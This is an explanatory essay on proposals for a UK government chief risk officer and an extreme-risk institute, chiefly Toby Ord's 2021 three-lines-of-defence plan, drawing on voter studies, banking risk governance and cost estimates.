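# Government Chief Risk Officers and Extreme-Risk Institutes

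## Why do governments under-prepare for extreme risks?

A government chief risk officer is a proposed senior official who would be responsible for how a whole government manages extreme risks. An extreme-risk institute is a proposed permanent body of experts that would research these risks, advise ministers on them and check the government's preparations. Interest in both grew after the Covid-19 pandemic. Toby Ord, then a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, combined them in a plan for the UK, *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach* (2021). A House of Lords committee called for a government chief risk officer in the same year. Both proposals are based on the view that governments in general prepare badly for rare and very large disasters, even when they know about them.

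An extreme risk is a possible event that would do severe and widespread damage to a whole society, whether or not it is likely. One example is a very large solar storm like the Carrington Event of 1859, the last on that scale. A repeat could bring down the electricity grid, which would stop water pumps and mobile phone masts from working. An existential risk is an extreme risk that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects, such as an engineered virus that killed everyone. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, including one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in ten from artificial intelligence whose aims conflict with human ones. These are one philosopher's rough judgements, but the case for better preparation would hold even if the chances were much lower.

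Many of the examples come from the UK, where the government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment of the main risks to the country and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. Each risk has a lead government department, the ministry responsible for planning for it. For a pandemic, that is the health ministry.

The most familiar explanation is timing. A minister has to pay for flood walls or vaccine factories now, but the benefit comes only when disaster strikes. If a disaster has a 1% chance of striking in any year, the chance that it strikes within a five-year parliament is only about 5%, though over an eighty-year life it is about 55%. So a precaution can be well worth the money for the public and still have about a 95% chance of bringing nothing to the government that bought it. Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired the Lords committee, said in a debate republished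 on the website Parallel Parliament that if you ask the chancellor to take money from schools and hospitals for something the world has never seen, “you are likely to get a dusty answer”. Another member of his committee added that resilience implies redundancy, so part of the money goes on capacity that nobody will ever use, which looks like waste in any single year's accounts.

Even when the disaster does come and the precaution works, few people notice, because nobody sees the flood that would have happened without a wall. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) contrasts this with disaster relief, where a household knows exactly what the cheque was worth and who sent it. News coverage probably widens this gap in visibility, since rescues are more likely to be reported than levee maintenance.

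### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra set out to measure whether American voters really do treat prevention and relief differently. They took federal disaster spending in the counties of the United States, sorted it into relief (crop-loss payments, emergency grants to families) and preparedness (flood control, firefighter training, earthquake planning), and matched it to estimates of disaster damage and to the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Their model, leaving out the extra controls, was:

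*incumbent party's vote share = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × its previous vote share + error*

The model measures damage and spending as logarithms of dollars per head over the three years before each election. The county effect controls for permanent features of a place, such as lying on a hurricane coast, and the year effect controls for the national mood. The model therefore compares each county with itself to test whether the president's party did better there when more money than usual had arrived.

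Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Federal spending was consistent with these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

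The same data can be used to estimate how much damage preparedness spending prevents. A county that had received 1% more preparedness money over the previous two election cycles suffered about 0.105% less damage in the current one. Damage in a typical four-year cycle was $47 billion, so a 1% increase in the preparedness budget, or $6.7 million, prevented about $49 million of damage within one cycle. That is a little over $7 for each dollar spent. Including benefits in later cycles, with a 4% interest rate and 6% annual depreciation, Healy and Malhotra estimate a return of about $15. This is an average over projects that governments had chosen to fund, presumably the more urgent ones. Healy and Malhotra say the next dollar would save somewhat less, but the return would have to be much lower before the spending stopped being worthwhile.

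Their results fit the simple story about election timing less well than people who cite the paper tend to assume. About 45% of preparedness money went to projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, so the sitting president could claim the credit, but voters did not reward those projects either. Money spent in the year before an election did not win many more votes than money spent earlier. Voters were short-sighted in the narrower sense that they did not reward spending that came before a disaster. They did reward direct payments to individuals, but relief that went to communities, for work such as clearing debris, won no detectable votes. Since almost all preparedness money goes to communities (only 0.4% went to individuals), part of voters' apparent dislike of prevention may be a preference for direct payments.

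Later studies disagree about how to interpret these findings. In *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, Morvan and Paty (2024) studied French mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Natural disasters hurt mayors' chances of re-election. Having a hazard-prevention plan reduced the damage to a town's budget, but voters gave the mayor no credit for it. This is useful support for the American result, because a mayor is much more directly involved in local flood defences than a president is.

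Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) object in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that election returns cannot show what voters want, so they surveyed people directly. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also favoured prevention. A second survey in 2023, after Covid had dropped out of the headlines, again found a strong preference for prevention, although support for spending more on it had fallen by 6.6 points. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had or had not raised disaster spending, and were told about the tax rises and programme cuts involved. Raising prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending.

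This result may not hold in real elections, because the respondents came from a commercial panel rather than a random sample, and the experiment told them plainly what the incumbent had spent on prevention, which real voters seldom know. To check it against actual votes, Gilens and colleagues found eleven state referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures had put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, against 75% of all referendums that legislatures put to voters over a similar period. With so few cases, the difference comes to less than one referendum, so voters seem to back prevention about as readily as other measures legislatures ask them to approve. Some of the votes also came soon after a disaster. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short goes further and tells officials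 that they are wrong to think voters will not reward them. His surveys support the claim that voters would reward prevention if they heard about it, but they do not overturn the finding that voters mostly haven't rewarded it in real elections.

A lack of information could reconcile the two sets of results, and Gilens and colleagues lean towards that explanation. On this account, officials underrate the public's interest in prevention, so they don't advertise it, and voters have nothing to reward. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* is consistent with this, finding that voters wanted more money for both, while legislators remained readier to pay for relief. Healy and Malhotra also offer a hint. In the late 1990s the US emergency agency ran a scheme called Project Impact, which gave selected communities up to $1 million each for local preparation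 and involved residents and businesses in the work. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, gained 1.9 points more in the counties that took part than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties could explain this. The Bush administration cancelled the scheme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Puget Sound area, where the preparations helped to limit the damage.

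If lack of information is the obstacle, a public official who regularly reported on the country's preparations might change politicians' incentives. This is an inference from studies of floods, storms and epidemics, which people have lived through. It is harder to know whether voters would reward spending to prepare for a catastrophe that has never happened, and that question can't be settled from these studies.

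### Ministries and memories

Voters are at most half of the explanation. Much preparation depends on decisions that no voter follows, and the way governments divide their work matters more for these. Extreme risks cut across ministries. Covid began as a medical emergency but also disrupted schools, supply chains and manufacturing. To prepare for a solar storm, the energy ministry would have to press for a tougher grid and find the money for it, while much of the benefit would go to water companies, hospitals and phone networks that other ministries oversee. Each ministry, considering its own share of the benefit, can sensibly decide that something else comes first.

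Giving every risk a lead government department determines who writes the plan but not who checks its quality. Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, Cambridge researchers whose findings Ord reproduces, could not identify a set process, body of expertise or oversight mechanism for checking these plans. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that the people responsible for a risk such as a novel pathogen need someone outside their own department, with real powers, to review their work.

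Planners also prepare for the last disaster. Influenza had topped British lists of concerns since the swine flu outbreak of 2009, and the government based its pandemic planning on it. The National Risk Register had a separate entry for emerging infectious diseases, the category that would include Covid-19, but according to Ord, the edition in force when the pandemic arrived put the toll at up to 100 deaths. In the Lords debate, Lord Arbuthnot contrasted that figure with the some 211,000 deaths by then. The pandemic influenza strategy contained no plan for a lockdown, which became one of the main responses to Covid-19. The government had ranked pandemics in its highest tier of security risks, and in 2019 an international index rated the UK among the best-prepared countries. The error lay in the kind of pandemic planners had in mind, and partly in assessment methods that give too little room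 to uncertain risks. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the official public investigation, found “fatal strategic flaws”, according to the MP Jim Shannon, quoted in Parallel Parliament (2026).

Several Asian governments did better against COVID-19, and Ord attributes this to their experience of SARS, another coronavirus, in the early 2000s. They too had prepared for their last disaster, but the next one happened to resemble it.

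Volcanic ash is a clearer example because the evidence was old and public. In 2010 an eruption in Iceland sent ash across European airspace and grounded flights for days, and another Icelandic volcano erupted in 2011. The British government added volcanic ash to its risk assessment in 2012. Yet Ord notes that historical records from the 1700s already suggested that such an event was highly probable. Identifying the risk required no new science, but it took the eruption to give the government a reason to look at the old records. By contrast, the central demand of the Lords committee's 2021 report, as summarised by Resilience First (2021), was to prepare for scenarios that include ones the country has never experienced.

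A recent shock can also draw money away from other dangers. After the attacks of September 2001, American priorities shifted to terrorism. Healy and Malhotra show that federal spending on hurricane, flood and earthquake preparedness fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election, held the year before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans.

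Attention then fades, even after a disaster that everyone has seen. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began improving the city's levees, with the work due for completion in 1978. The date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina arrived. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% called hurricane protection their top concern. The survey questions differed slightly, so the real fall is probably smaller, but the difference in wording is unlikely to explain all of it. Governments also let safeguards lapse. Ord, drawing on work by the International Monetary Fund, describes a cycle in which they tighten financial rules after a crash and loosen them before the next. Shortly before Covid reached Britain, the government disbanded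 the ministerial committee on threats, hazards and resilience, which it later had to revive. The then defence secretary described the change as a consolidation of committees.

### Where governments do plan for decades

Governments can overcome these causes of under-preparation. Britain builds nuclear-armed submarines that will enter service long after the ministers who ordered them have left office. In a debate published by Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot cited the programme as evidence that governments can prepare for an enemy "over the horizon". Elected governments, including Britain's in 1997, have given central banks control of interest rates so that ministers cannot cut them to win elections. Nuclear power stations operate under licences from a regulator whose inspectors work to prevent accidents that most of them will never see.

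Defence, monetary policy and nuclear safety each have a dedicated institution, which pandemic planning and protection from solar storms have lacked. Staff at the defence ministry, the central bank and the nuclear regulator make careers in these fields, whereas a civil servant who plans for a rare disaster inside a health or energy ministry competes with everything else that ministry does. These institutions' duties are also set out in statute or in contracts that are expensive to break, so officials would have to decide to neglect them rather than let them slip in a busy year. The institutions also get frequent feedback, because inflation figures come out every month, nuclear inspectors find faults and near misses, and rival states hold exercises and build ships. Defence also employs people and buys from firms in particular constituencies, which gives voters there a reason to support it.

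A government could copy some features of defence planning when preparing for other extreme risks. It can make someone responsible for the risk, write a duty into law and protect a budget. Feedback is harder to provide for an event that may come once in two centuries, although exercises and outside inspection can partly replace it. A government cannot copy the visible adversary, which may matter more than admirers of defence planning allow. Healy and Malhotra make a related point about airport security, which governments funded generously and perhaps excessively after 2001: passengers could see it and remembered why it was there.

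The three fields are imperfect models. Independent central banks did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis. People first complained about preparing to fight the last war because of generals, who had long horizons, large budgets and their own ministry. A permanent owner can keep money and attention on a danger after the public has lost interest, but it can also spend decades preparing for the wrong one. For this reason, advocates of a government chief risk officer usually want independent experts to check the work.

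## How would the three-lines-of-defence proposal work?

Ord borrowed his design from banking. A large bank usually divides the control of risk among three groups of staff. Traders and loan officers have to manage the risks they take. A separate risk department sets limits on those risks and monitors whether staff keep to them. Internal auditors, who do neither job, check that the arrangement works and report to the board of directors. The groups are called lines of defence because a reckless loan should have to get past all three before it can harm the bank.

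The three-lines-of-defence model dates from the 1990s, according to *Board and management assume pivotal role as IIA updates the three lines*, an article by the consultancy Treliant. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, adopted it in a 2013 position paper, according to CPA Québec's *Corporate Governance*. By then, many British banks were using it with their regulators' encouragement.

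IIA (2020) announced a revised version without the word "defence", because decisions about risk also involve seizing opportunities. Several points in the new version matter to anyone copying the model into government. The lines are roles rather than departments, so one team may both run an activity and oversee its risks. All the roles operate at once, even though they are numbered. Specialists can advise and object, but the people who run an activity remain responsible for managing its risks. Auditors should not vouch for work they were recently responsible for. A governing body, such as a company's board, sits above everyone else, decides how much risk to accept and answers for the results.

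Ord's 2021 working paper gives the most detailed account of how a government could use the model. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), a June 2021 report for the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, recommended the same structure. Small units inside ministries would manage extreme risks day to day. A government chief risk officer, with an Office for Risk Management, would oversee them. An extreme-risk institute outside government would check the work of both.

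### Eight units inside ministries

When *Future Proof* came out, Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* treated the officer as the report's most important idea. But 24 of the 48 posts in Ord's plan are for civil servants in the ministries, who would work in eight "risk ownership units" of two to six people. The table uses his staffing and cost figures. The business and energy ministry in the table was a single department in 2021, but the government has since broken it up.

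| Unit | Where it would sit | Staff | Cost a year | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Business and energy ministry | 3 | £260,000 | AI safety research, tracking progress in AI, technical expertise in government |
| Biological security | Health ministry or its health-protection body | 6 | £514,000 | Biological weapons, pandemics, screening of DNA orders |
| Extreme climate change | Business and energy ministry or environment ministry | 3 | £259,000 | The roughly 5% chance of warming by more than six degrees |
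| Defence and cybersecurity | Defence ministry | 3 | £272,000 | Keeping AI out of nuclear command systems, frequent exercises |
| Electrical grid | Business and energy ministry or Cabinet Office | 2 | £182,000 | Solar storms, electromagnetic pulses, cyberattacks |
| Extreme risks research | UKRI, the national research funder | 3 | £248,000 | Research on AI, biosecurity and forecasting |
| Extreme risk management | Cabinet Office or Treasury | 2 | £182,000 | The National Security Risk Assessment, Treasury rules on long-term spending |
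| International risk management | Foreign ministry | 2 | £172,000 | Nuclear safeguards, a treaty on risks to humanity's future |

A typical unit has a head, one official who deals with the government chief risk officer's staff and another who deals with the rest of the ministry. In the smallest units, one official deals with both. Only the biosecurity and research units have people for particular projects. In the biosecurity unit, for example, one official might work on requiring companies that make custom DNA to screen their orders for dangerous pathogens. Most of the units are therefore more go-betweens than teams of specialists, and their main job would be to get a much larger ministry to act. The two people in the grid unit would commission a study of what the grid needs and then press for others to do the work, such as protecting transformers.

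Ord insists that the units should belong fully to their ministries and that colleagues should not see them as part of the officer's staff. The ministry has the budget, the contacts with industry and the policies that need changing. If a unit answered to someone at the centre, the rest of the ministry could treat the risk as somebody else's problem and might tell the unit as little as possible. For much the same reason, the IIA makes the people who run an activity responsible for its risks. Ord and colleagues add that the minister must understand and support the unit, and that it should cover ordinary risks as well as extreme ones.

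The drawback of placing a unit inside a ministry is that its staff would share the ministry's loyalties. The AI unit would sit in the ministry that promotes British business, and its head's prospects would depend on managers who want AI companies to grow. This conflict of interest, which is similar to that of a trader in a bank, is the reason for having someone outside the ministry check the unit's work.

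Two of the eight units fit the model badly. The research unit would commission studies but own no risk. The risk management unit would reform the National Security Risk Assessment and the Treasury's rules on long-term spending, which apply to every ministry, so its work looks more like the officer's. Ord suggests the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, then the Cabinet Office's emergency-planning team, as a possible home for both this unit and the officer's staff. The 2020 version of the model allows such blending, but blending weakens the separation Ord wanted.

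### What passes between the lines

The institute would study extreme risks, including any that no minister is clearly responsible for, and send its recommendations to the government chief risk officer. The officer would choose which to adopt, assign each risk to a minister and judge whether the ministry's plan was good enough. The officer's staff would also help ministries that lacked the expertise to write a plan. The institute would publish its own report alongside each National Security Risk Assessment and each government spending review, to give ministers and Parliament a second opinion when setting priorities and budgets.

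Ord's staffing lists show how he expected this to work from day to day. The AI unit and the chief risk officer's staff each have an official who deals with the other, and the institute has an AI expert. Biosecurity, climate and defence have similar arrangements, while one official on the officer's staff covers both the grid and international work. This costs little and everyone knows whom to call, but a single resignation could break the contact between these bodies.

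The officer's staff would also run regular vulnerability assessments. A conventional risk assessment rates how likely an event is and how much damage it would do. A vulnerability assessment also considers how well the country could cope, given the strength of existing precautions, the government's ability to manage the crisis and how fast events would move. A flood that builds over several days and a cyberattack that takes minutes might do equal damage, but the government would need to prepare for them very differently.

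An Oversight Committee would bring the three lines together, and the officer would report to its chair as well as to a senior civil servant. Ord's working paper proposes the head of the institute as chair, whereas *Future Proof* also allows a parliamentarian. A parliamentarian looks like the better choice. In a company, the risk officer's independent reporting line usually runs to a director who chairs the board's risk committee, not to the chief auditor. If the head of the institute chaired the committee, they would be auditing the work of an officer who reported to them, and would bear some of the blame for anything the audit found.

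### What it would cost

Ord puts the running cost of the three lines at £4.12 million a year: £2.08 million for the units, £999,000 for the officer and ten staff, and £1.02 million for the institute. (These figures add up to about £4.10 million.) A further £4.14 million would go into a fund for the officer to begin the changes that Ord's experts recommended, for a total of £8.26 million.

The working paper is inconsistent about whether the fund recurs. Its summary gives the running costs as an annual figure but describes the fund as a pot for "initial changes", without saying that the government would refill it. The annexes call the fund annual and put the plan's total cost at £8.26 million a year. The annexes are probably right, since most of the fund would pay salaries, and *Future Proof* also gives the cost as £8.3 million a year. Over a five-year parliament, the plan would cost about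 £41 million if the fund recurs and about £25 million if it does not.

AI would receive £2.45 million, about 30% of the whole plan's cost. The three-person unit would receive £260,000 of this, and the annexes set aside the other £2.19 million, more than half of the fund, for AI projects. Of that £2.19 million, £570,000 a year would pay for six experts in a new body to track what AI systems can do and how they affect society. The other £1.62 million would pay for a recruitment scheme and 16 new AI posts across government.

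The most expensive AI proposal is missing from these totals. Ord wants the government to provide free computing power for research on AI safety and on socially useful applications, but his paper gives no price. *Future Proof* puts it at £35 million a year, more than four times the cost of everything else in the three-lines plan. Ord also gives no price for the physical work on the grid, a research fund or a national system for sequencing undiagnosed infections.

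The £8.26 million would therefore mostly pay for people to find out what needs doing and press for it. *Future Proof* compares the cost of better preparation with the more than £300 billion that Covid-19 cost Britain in 2020, but this makes the plan look like better value than it is, because much of what would reduce the damage costs extra. The estimates are also rough. A proposed authority to check the safety of military software costs £538,000 a year in the working paper and £5 million in *Future Proof*. The later report also lists some projects, such as tracking AI progress, separately from the £8.3 million that already seems to include them, so adding up its figures would probably count some of the money twice. Even so, the plan and the computing power together would cost about £43 million a year, which is very little for a national government.

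### An illustration: an AI model that helps attackers

The following case is invented and uses only the bodies in the 2021 plan. A company releases a new AI model. Within weeks, outside researchers show in laboratory tests that, with its help, moderately skilled hackers can break into the control systems of electricity substations.

The six experts who track AI progress would be the most likely to notice the laboratory result and would alert the AI unit. Two of the unit's three officials are coordinators, so the unit would need help to judge whether the result would hold for real substations. Some of the 16 AI specialists elsewhere in government could help.

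It is less obvious who would own the risk. The danger comes from an AI model, takes the form of a cyberattack and falls on the grid, and Ord proposes a separate unit for each of these. Each unit could reasonably claim the risk or wait for another to deal with it. The government chief risk officer would be most useful here, because they could assign the risk to a particular minister. The energy minister would be a sensible choice, since their ministry already deals with the network companies. The grid unit would then draw up a plan covering which control systems to disconnect from the internet, how fast the companies must repair known flaws and how engineers would restart the network by hand. Meanwhile, the AI unit would ask the developer to restrict the model, and the defence unit would advise on who might use it.

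The officer's staff would assess the plan. They might find that it would work against an attack on one network company but not against attacks on five at once, and send it back.

If the minister did nothing, the officer would have few options. Ord would let the officer hold ministers to account for their plans and take a dispute to the Cabinet Secretary, the government's most senior civil servant, and to the Oversight Committee. Ord does not list powers to order a network company to spend money, move funds between ministries or stop a developer from offering a model. Ministers, regulators and Parliament would keep whatever powers they have over these matters, so in practice only the prime minister could force a reluctant minister to act. The officer could make sure that the prime minister knew about the problem and that a written warning existed.

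The institute would check the result. Its staff would have security clearance, so they could read the plan. Ord's fund also pays for a six-person red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. One of its suggested exercises is a major cyberattack on British infrastructure. The team could use the same AI model to attack the improved defences, and the institute could tell the officer and Parliament whether they held. The institute could start before the ministry had finished, because the lines can work at the same time. That matters for AI because a new model could appear before a full round of planning, review and audit was over.

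The check would be weaker if the institute had recommended the defences itself. The IIA lets auditors give advice, but not vouch for work they were recently responsible for. Ord's list of duties for the officer's staff includes carrying out the institute's recommendations, which comes close to making the institute responsible for whatever it later inspects. A simple precaution would be to have different people do the advising and the auditing.

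### How far a government resembles a bank

In a bank, the board sits above all three lines and can settle disputes between them. It decides how much risk to accept, and the chief executive answers to it for a single budget. Losses appear in the accounts in pounds, and everyone involved at least agrees that the bank should not fail. If the risk department warns that the bank has lent too much against property, the board can order the bank to lend less.

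The British government has no exact equivalent of a board. The cabinet resembles one, but its members are the ministers who own the risks, so they would be overseeing themselves. Parliament is more independent but does not run the ministries. The prime minister can dismiss ministers but also depends on their support, and the ministers compete with one another for money and sometimes for the prime minister's job. A ministry that neglected the grid would also show no loss in its accounts, and would look thrifty until a storm came.

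Governments also disagree about aims much more than banks do, and some of Ord's recommendations show why this is a problem. He suggests that the climate unit explore a tax on transport and heating fuels whose revenue would fund equal payments to everyone. He also wants the defence ministry to change its definition of autonomous weapons and the Treasury to give more weight to the distant future. These may be good ideas, but parties fight elections over questions like fuel tax. A bank's risk officer who blocks a trade is enforcing a limit set by the board, whereas a government chief risk officer who pressed for a fuel tax would be taking sides in a political argument. A new government might well respond by abolishing the post. The post would be safer, and the officer probably more useful, if the officer judged whether ministers' plans would work and left the choice of policy to them.

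A government could copy the model despite these differences. Parliament can question ministers in public, a pressure that bank executives seldom face from their boards. But the government would still have to decide who oversees the three lines. The Oversight Committee is a weak substitute for a board because it controls no budget and cannot dismiss a minister.

### Blurred responsibility

The three-lines model failed at many banks even though they had boards, budgets and measurable losses. After the 2008 financial crisis, in which the taxpayer's cash outlay on rescuing banks peaked at £133 billion, Parliament appointed members of both Houses to a Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards to find out what had gone wrong. Its report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), concluded that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security", blurred responsibilities and diluted accountability.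 Risk officers and auditors lacked the status to challenge front-line staff, and much of the system became box-ticking. When things went wrong, senior executives claimed that everyone had been party to the decision. The commission called this the Murder on the Orient Express defence, after the Agatha Christie novel in which the suspects commit the crime together. Ord calls the model best practice in industry and does not discuss the commission's findings, which were published eight years before he wrote.

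Defenders of the model blame the banks for applying it badly. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, which represents the profession in Britain, welcomed the report and read it as criticising banks for blurring the three lines. Auditors have an interest in that reading, and it is hard to disprove, since almost any failure can be blamed on poor execution. Still, the commission's proposed remedy is compatible with it. The commission wanted banks to assign each key responsibility to a named senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work or taking the decision in a group. It also wanted heads of risk and internal audit to have direct access to the board. Bankers who failed in their duties could face fines or a ban from the industry, and a few could go to prison for recklessness. In its *BoE response to final report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards*, the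 Bank of England adopted the commission's principle that "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned". A later Treasury Committee hearing confirms that the regime for senior managers became law.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) notes further complaints that the model is bureaucratic, that auditors may lack the skills they need and that information often fails to pass between the lines. The last two problems would be serious in a plan that gives each risk one expert at the institute. Some critics have proposed four or five lines, but the paper quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya, who in 2018 still considered the three-line version the most carefully worked out system available. The paper leaves open whether empirical evidence shows that the model is effective. Ord's case therefore depends much more on the logic of separating the people who manage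 a risk from the people who check them than on proof that organisations with three lines suffer fewer disasters.

Ord and colleagues do answer a related objection, that the structure would create another isolated government body. They reply that the main problem is a lack of clear accountability rather than poor coordination, and that without an officer in charge, urgent business will always push extreme risks aside. They also mention a lighter option, in which the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, would do the independent checking. This would save the cost of an institute, but the audit office would lack the institute's expertise in extreme risks.

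Their reply would be more convincing if the design were clearer about who is accountable. They describe the officer as a "single point of accountability" for managing risks across government, yet ministers would remain accountable for the risks assigned to their departments. If the plan for the grid failed, both could use the bankers' excuse, with the minister blaming the officer who had approved the plan and the officer blaming the minister whose staff had written it.

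The banking reforms suggest a way to fix this. One named person in each ministry could be responsible for the plan, and the officer only for judging it honestly and on time. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, has proposed a modified version of the three lines that would do part of this. According to Civil Service World's *Government needs ‘fundamental culture change’ to risk management after Covid*, the think tank's version leaves day-to-day risk management with departments and makes permanent secretaries, the civil servants who run them, explicitly responsible for contingency planning. Permanent secretaries tend to outlast ministers, which helps with risks that take decades to appear. But they would not face anything like the fines and bans the commission wanted for bankers, so naming them would probably change their behaviour less.

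## What would a government chief risk officer do, and do such officers have influence?

A government chief risk officer would decide who must plan for each risk, check the plans and report the bad ones. Ministers and their departments would still stockpile vaccines and run the emergency services. The post would therefore depend on influence more than most senior government jobs do. Banks and government departments have employed chief risk officers for years, so there is some evidence about how much influence they have.

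### The officer's powers

Ord proposes letting the officer assign each risk to a minister, which matters most for risks that involve several departments, such as a global food shortage. In Britain, though, the prime minister decides which minister does what, so an official could use this power only with the prime minister's backing.

The officer would also judge whether departments' plans were good enough. Ord wants the remit to cover every risk the government manages, but only five of the officer's ten staff would work on policy, and they could examine only a few plans closely each year. The staff would also advise and train the departments they were judging, and people who have helped to write a plan tend to judge it leniently.

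Regular vulnerability assessments would help the officer decide where to look first. For example, if water companies had rehearsed for drought but hospitals had never practised working without computers, the officer should start with the hospitals. Ord also wants the assessors to consider how "external" a threat is, presumably because a government has less control over dangers that begin abroad or in nature than over those it creates itself.

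The last power is to report failures. Ord says the officer should hold ministers to account, but he sets no deadline for ministers to reply and does not require the officer to publish. A damning assessment could stay inside government unless the extreme-risk institute or the Oversight Committee made it public.

Other proposals for officers with similar titles describe different jobs. The Government Actuary's Department's *Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer?* (2022) compares two of them. The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, wanted someone to "proactively manage the identification and resolution of system-wide concerns". A Lords committee wanted the officer to head an office that set standards and audited preparedness. The department concludes that neither officer would be responsible for managing risks. That is clearer for the Lords' version, because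 an officer who managed the resolution of problems, as the MPs proposed, would probably come to share responsibility for them. In 2023 the National Audit Office asked the Cabinet Office to consider a chief risk adviser, who might have no power beyond persuasion, according to CIR Magazine's *UK government underprepared for extreme weather events*. ITPro's *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* describes the most recent variant, a chief resilience officer working alongside a cabinet minister for resilience.

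### Why the officer would have two bosses

Ord's officer would report separately to the Cabinet Secretary and the chair of an independent Oversight Committee, to make it harder for either boss to bury bad news. The Cabinet Secretary serves the prime minister and works every week with the permanent secretaries who run departments. An officer whose budget and next job depended on the Cabinet Secretary alone would have good reason to soften a report that embarrassed any of these people. With a second reporting line, the officer could take the report to someone outside that group. Most of the benefit would probably come from the Cabinet Secretary knowing this in advance.

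HBOS, a British bank that needed rescuing in 2008, illustrates the problem. Paul Moore, its former head of regulatory risk, told MPs in 2009 that the chief executive had dismissed him after he warned about the bank's aggressive sales culture. HBOS denied that his warnings were the reason. The accountants KPMG investigated at the bank's request and rejected his claims, but they were also its auditors, so outsiders had no easy way to tell who was right.

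A second reporting line protects the officer only if it leads to someone with some power. Sir David Walker's 2009 review of how British banks were governed recommended that a bank should need its board's agreement to remove its chief risk officer. Ord does not say who could dismiss the government's officer. He is also inconsistent about where the officer's team would sit, saying that it would ideally be an extension of the Cabinet Office's emergency-planning secretariat and also that it would ideally be a non-departmental public body, which ministers would not run from day to day. The officer would be closer to decisions in the secretariat but harder to silence in a public body.

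The proposed salary may also be too low to give the officer enough influence. Ord says that the officer must be "very senior", but he budgets for a salary of £120,000, when permanent secretaries earned at least £150,000. With overheads, the officer would cost about £193,000 a year, the same as the biosecurity liaison officer he proposes elsewhere in the paper. Whitehall is very conscious of rank, and someone paid £120,000 would find it hard to tell a permanent secretary that a plan was inadequate. A higher salary would add very little to the cost of the scheme.

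### What happened at banks

*The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (Ellul, 2015) notes that many people blamed the 2008 financial crisis partly on weak risk management. Before the crisis, researchers had paid little attention to how banks organised risk management, according to *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Kirschenmann, 2011), a commentary on one of the early studies.

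That study, *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012), tested whether banks did better if their chief risk officer reported to the board of directors rather than to the chief executive. It covered up to 372 American banks in 2007 and 2008, and measured performance by the return from holding a bank's shares throughout the crisis and by profit as a share of shareholders' equity. Banks whose officer reported directly to the board did significantly better on both measures, which for share returns meant smaller losses. More familiar signs of good governance, such as independent directors, mostly made no detectable difference or were associated with worse results.

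This supports giving the officer a reporting line to someone other than the chief executive. It supports Ord's exact design less strongly, because Aebi and colleagues compared officers who reported to the board with those who reported to the chief executive or someone else in the bank, and Ord's officer would have both kinds of boss.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at about 70 large American bank holding companies. A company scored higher if, for example, it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive paid nearly as much as the chief executive, and if the directors on its risk committee had banking experience. Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score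 in one year also went with smaller falls in a company's shares on their worst trading days the next year.

Neither study proves that the officers caused the better results. A cautious board is likely to give its risk officer high status and to avoid reckless lending, and it might have avoided such lending without the officer. There is some evidence that caution is a lasting trait. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz (2012), in *This Time Is the Same*, found that American banks whose shares did badly in the financial crisis of 1998 tended to do badly again in 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli partly deal with this by following the same companies over time, so permanent differences between banks cannot explain their result, but a change within a bank still could. For example, a new chief executive determined to reduce risk might promote the risk officer and cut back reckless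 lending in the same year.

The studies may also understate the officers' value, because regulators and boards are most likely to insist on a powerful risk officer at a bank that already worries them. On balance, status and independence probably help, but by less than the raw comparisons suggest.

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that failed in March 2023, is often used as an example of the danger of leaving the post empty. Its chief risk officer stepped down in April 2022, and the bank went about eight months without one while rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. The vacancy probably made things worse, but the bank's problems began earlier. It had acquired many of those bonds while it still had a risk officer, and it had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure found that managers had responded to one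 breach by changing their model's assumptions, which made the risk look smaller. The bank had evidently stopped taking the risk officer's job seriously, since it left the post empty for most of a year. A law creating a government chief risk officer should at least limit how long the post may stay vacant.

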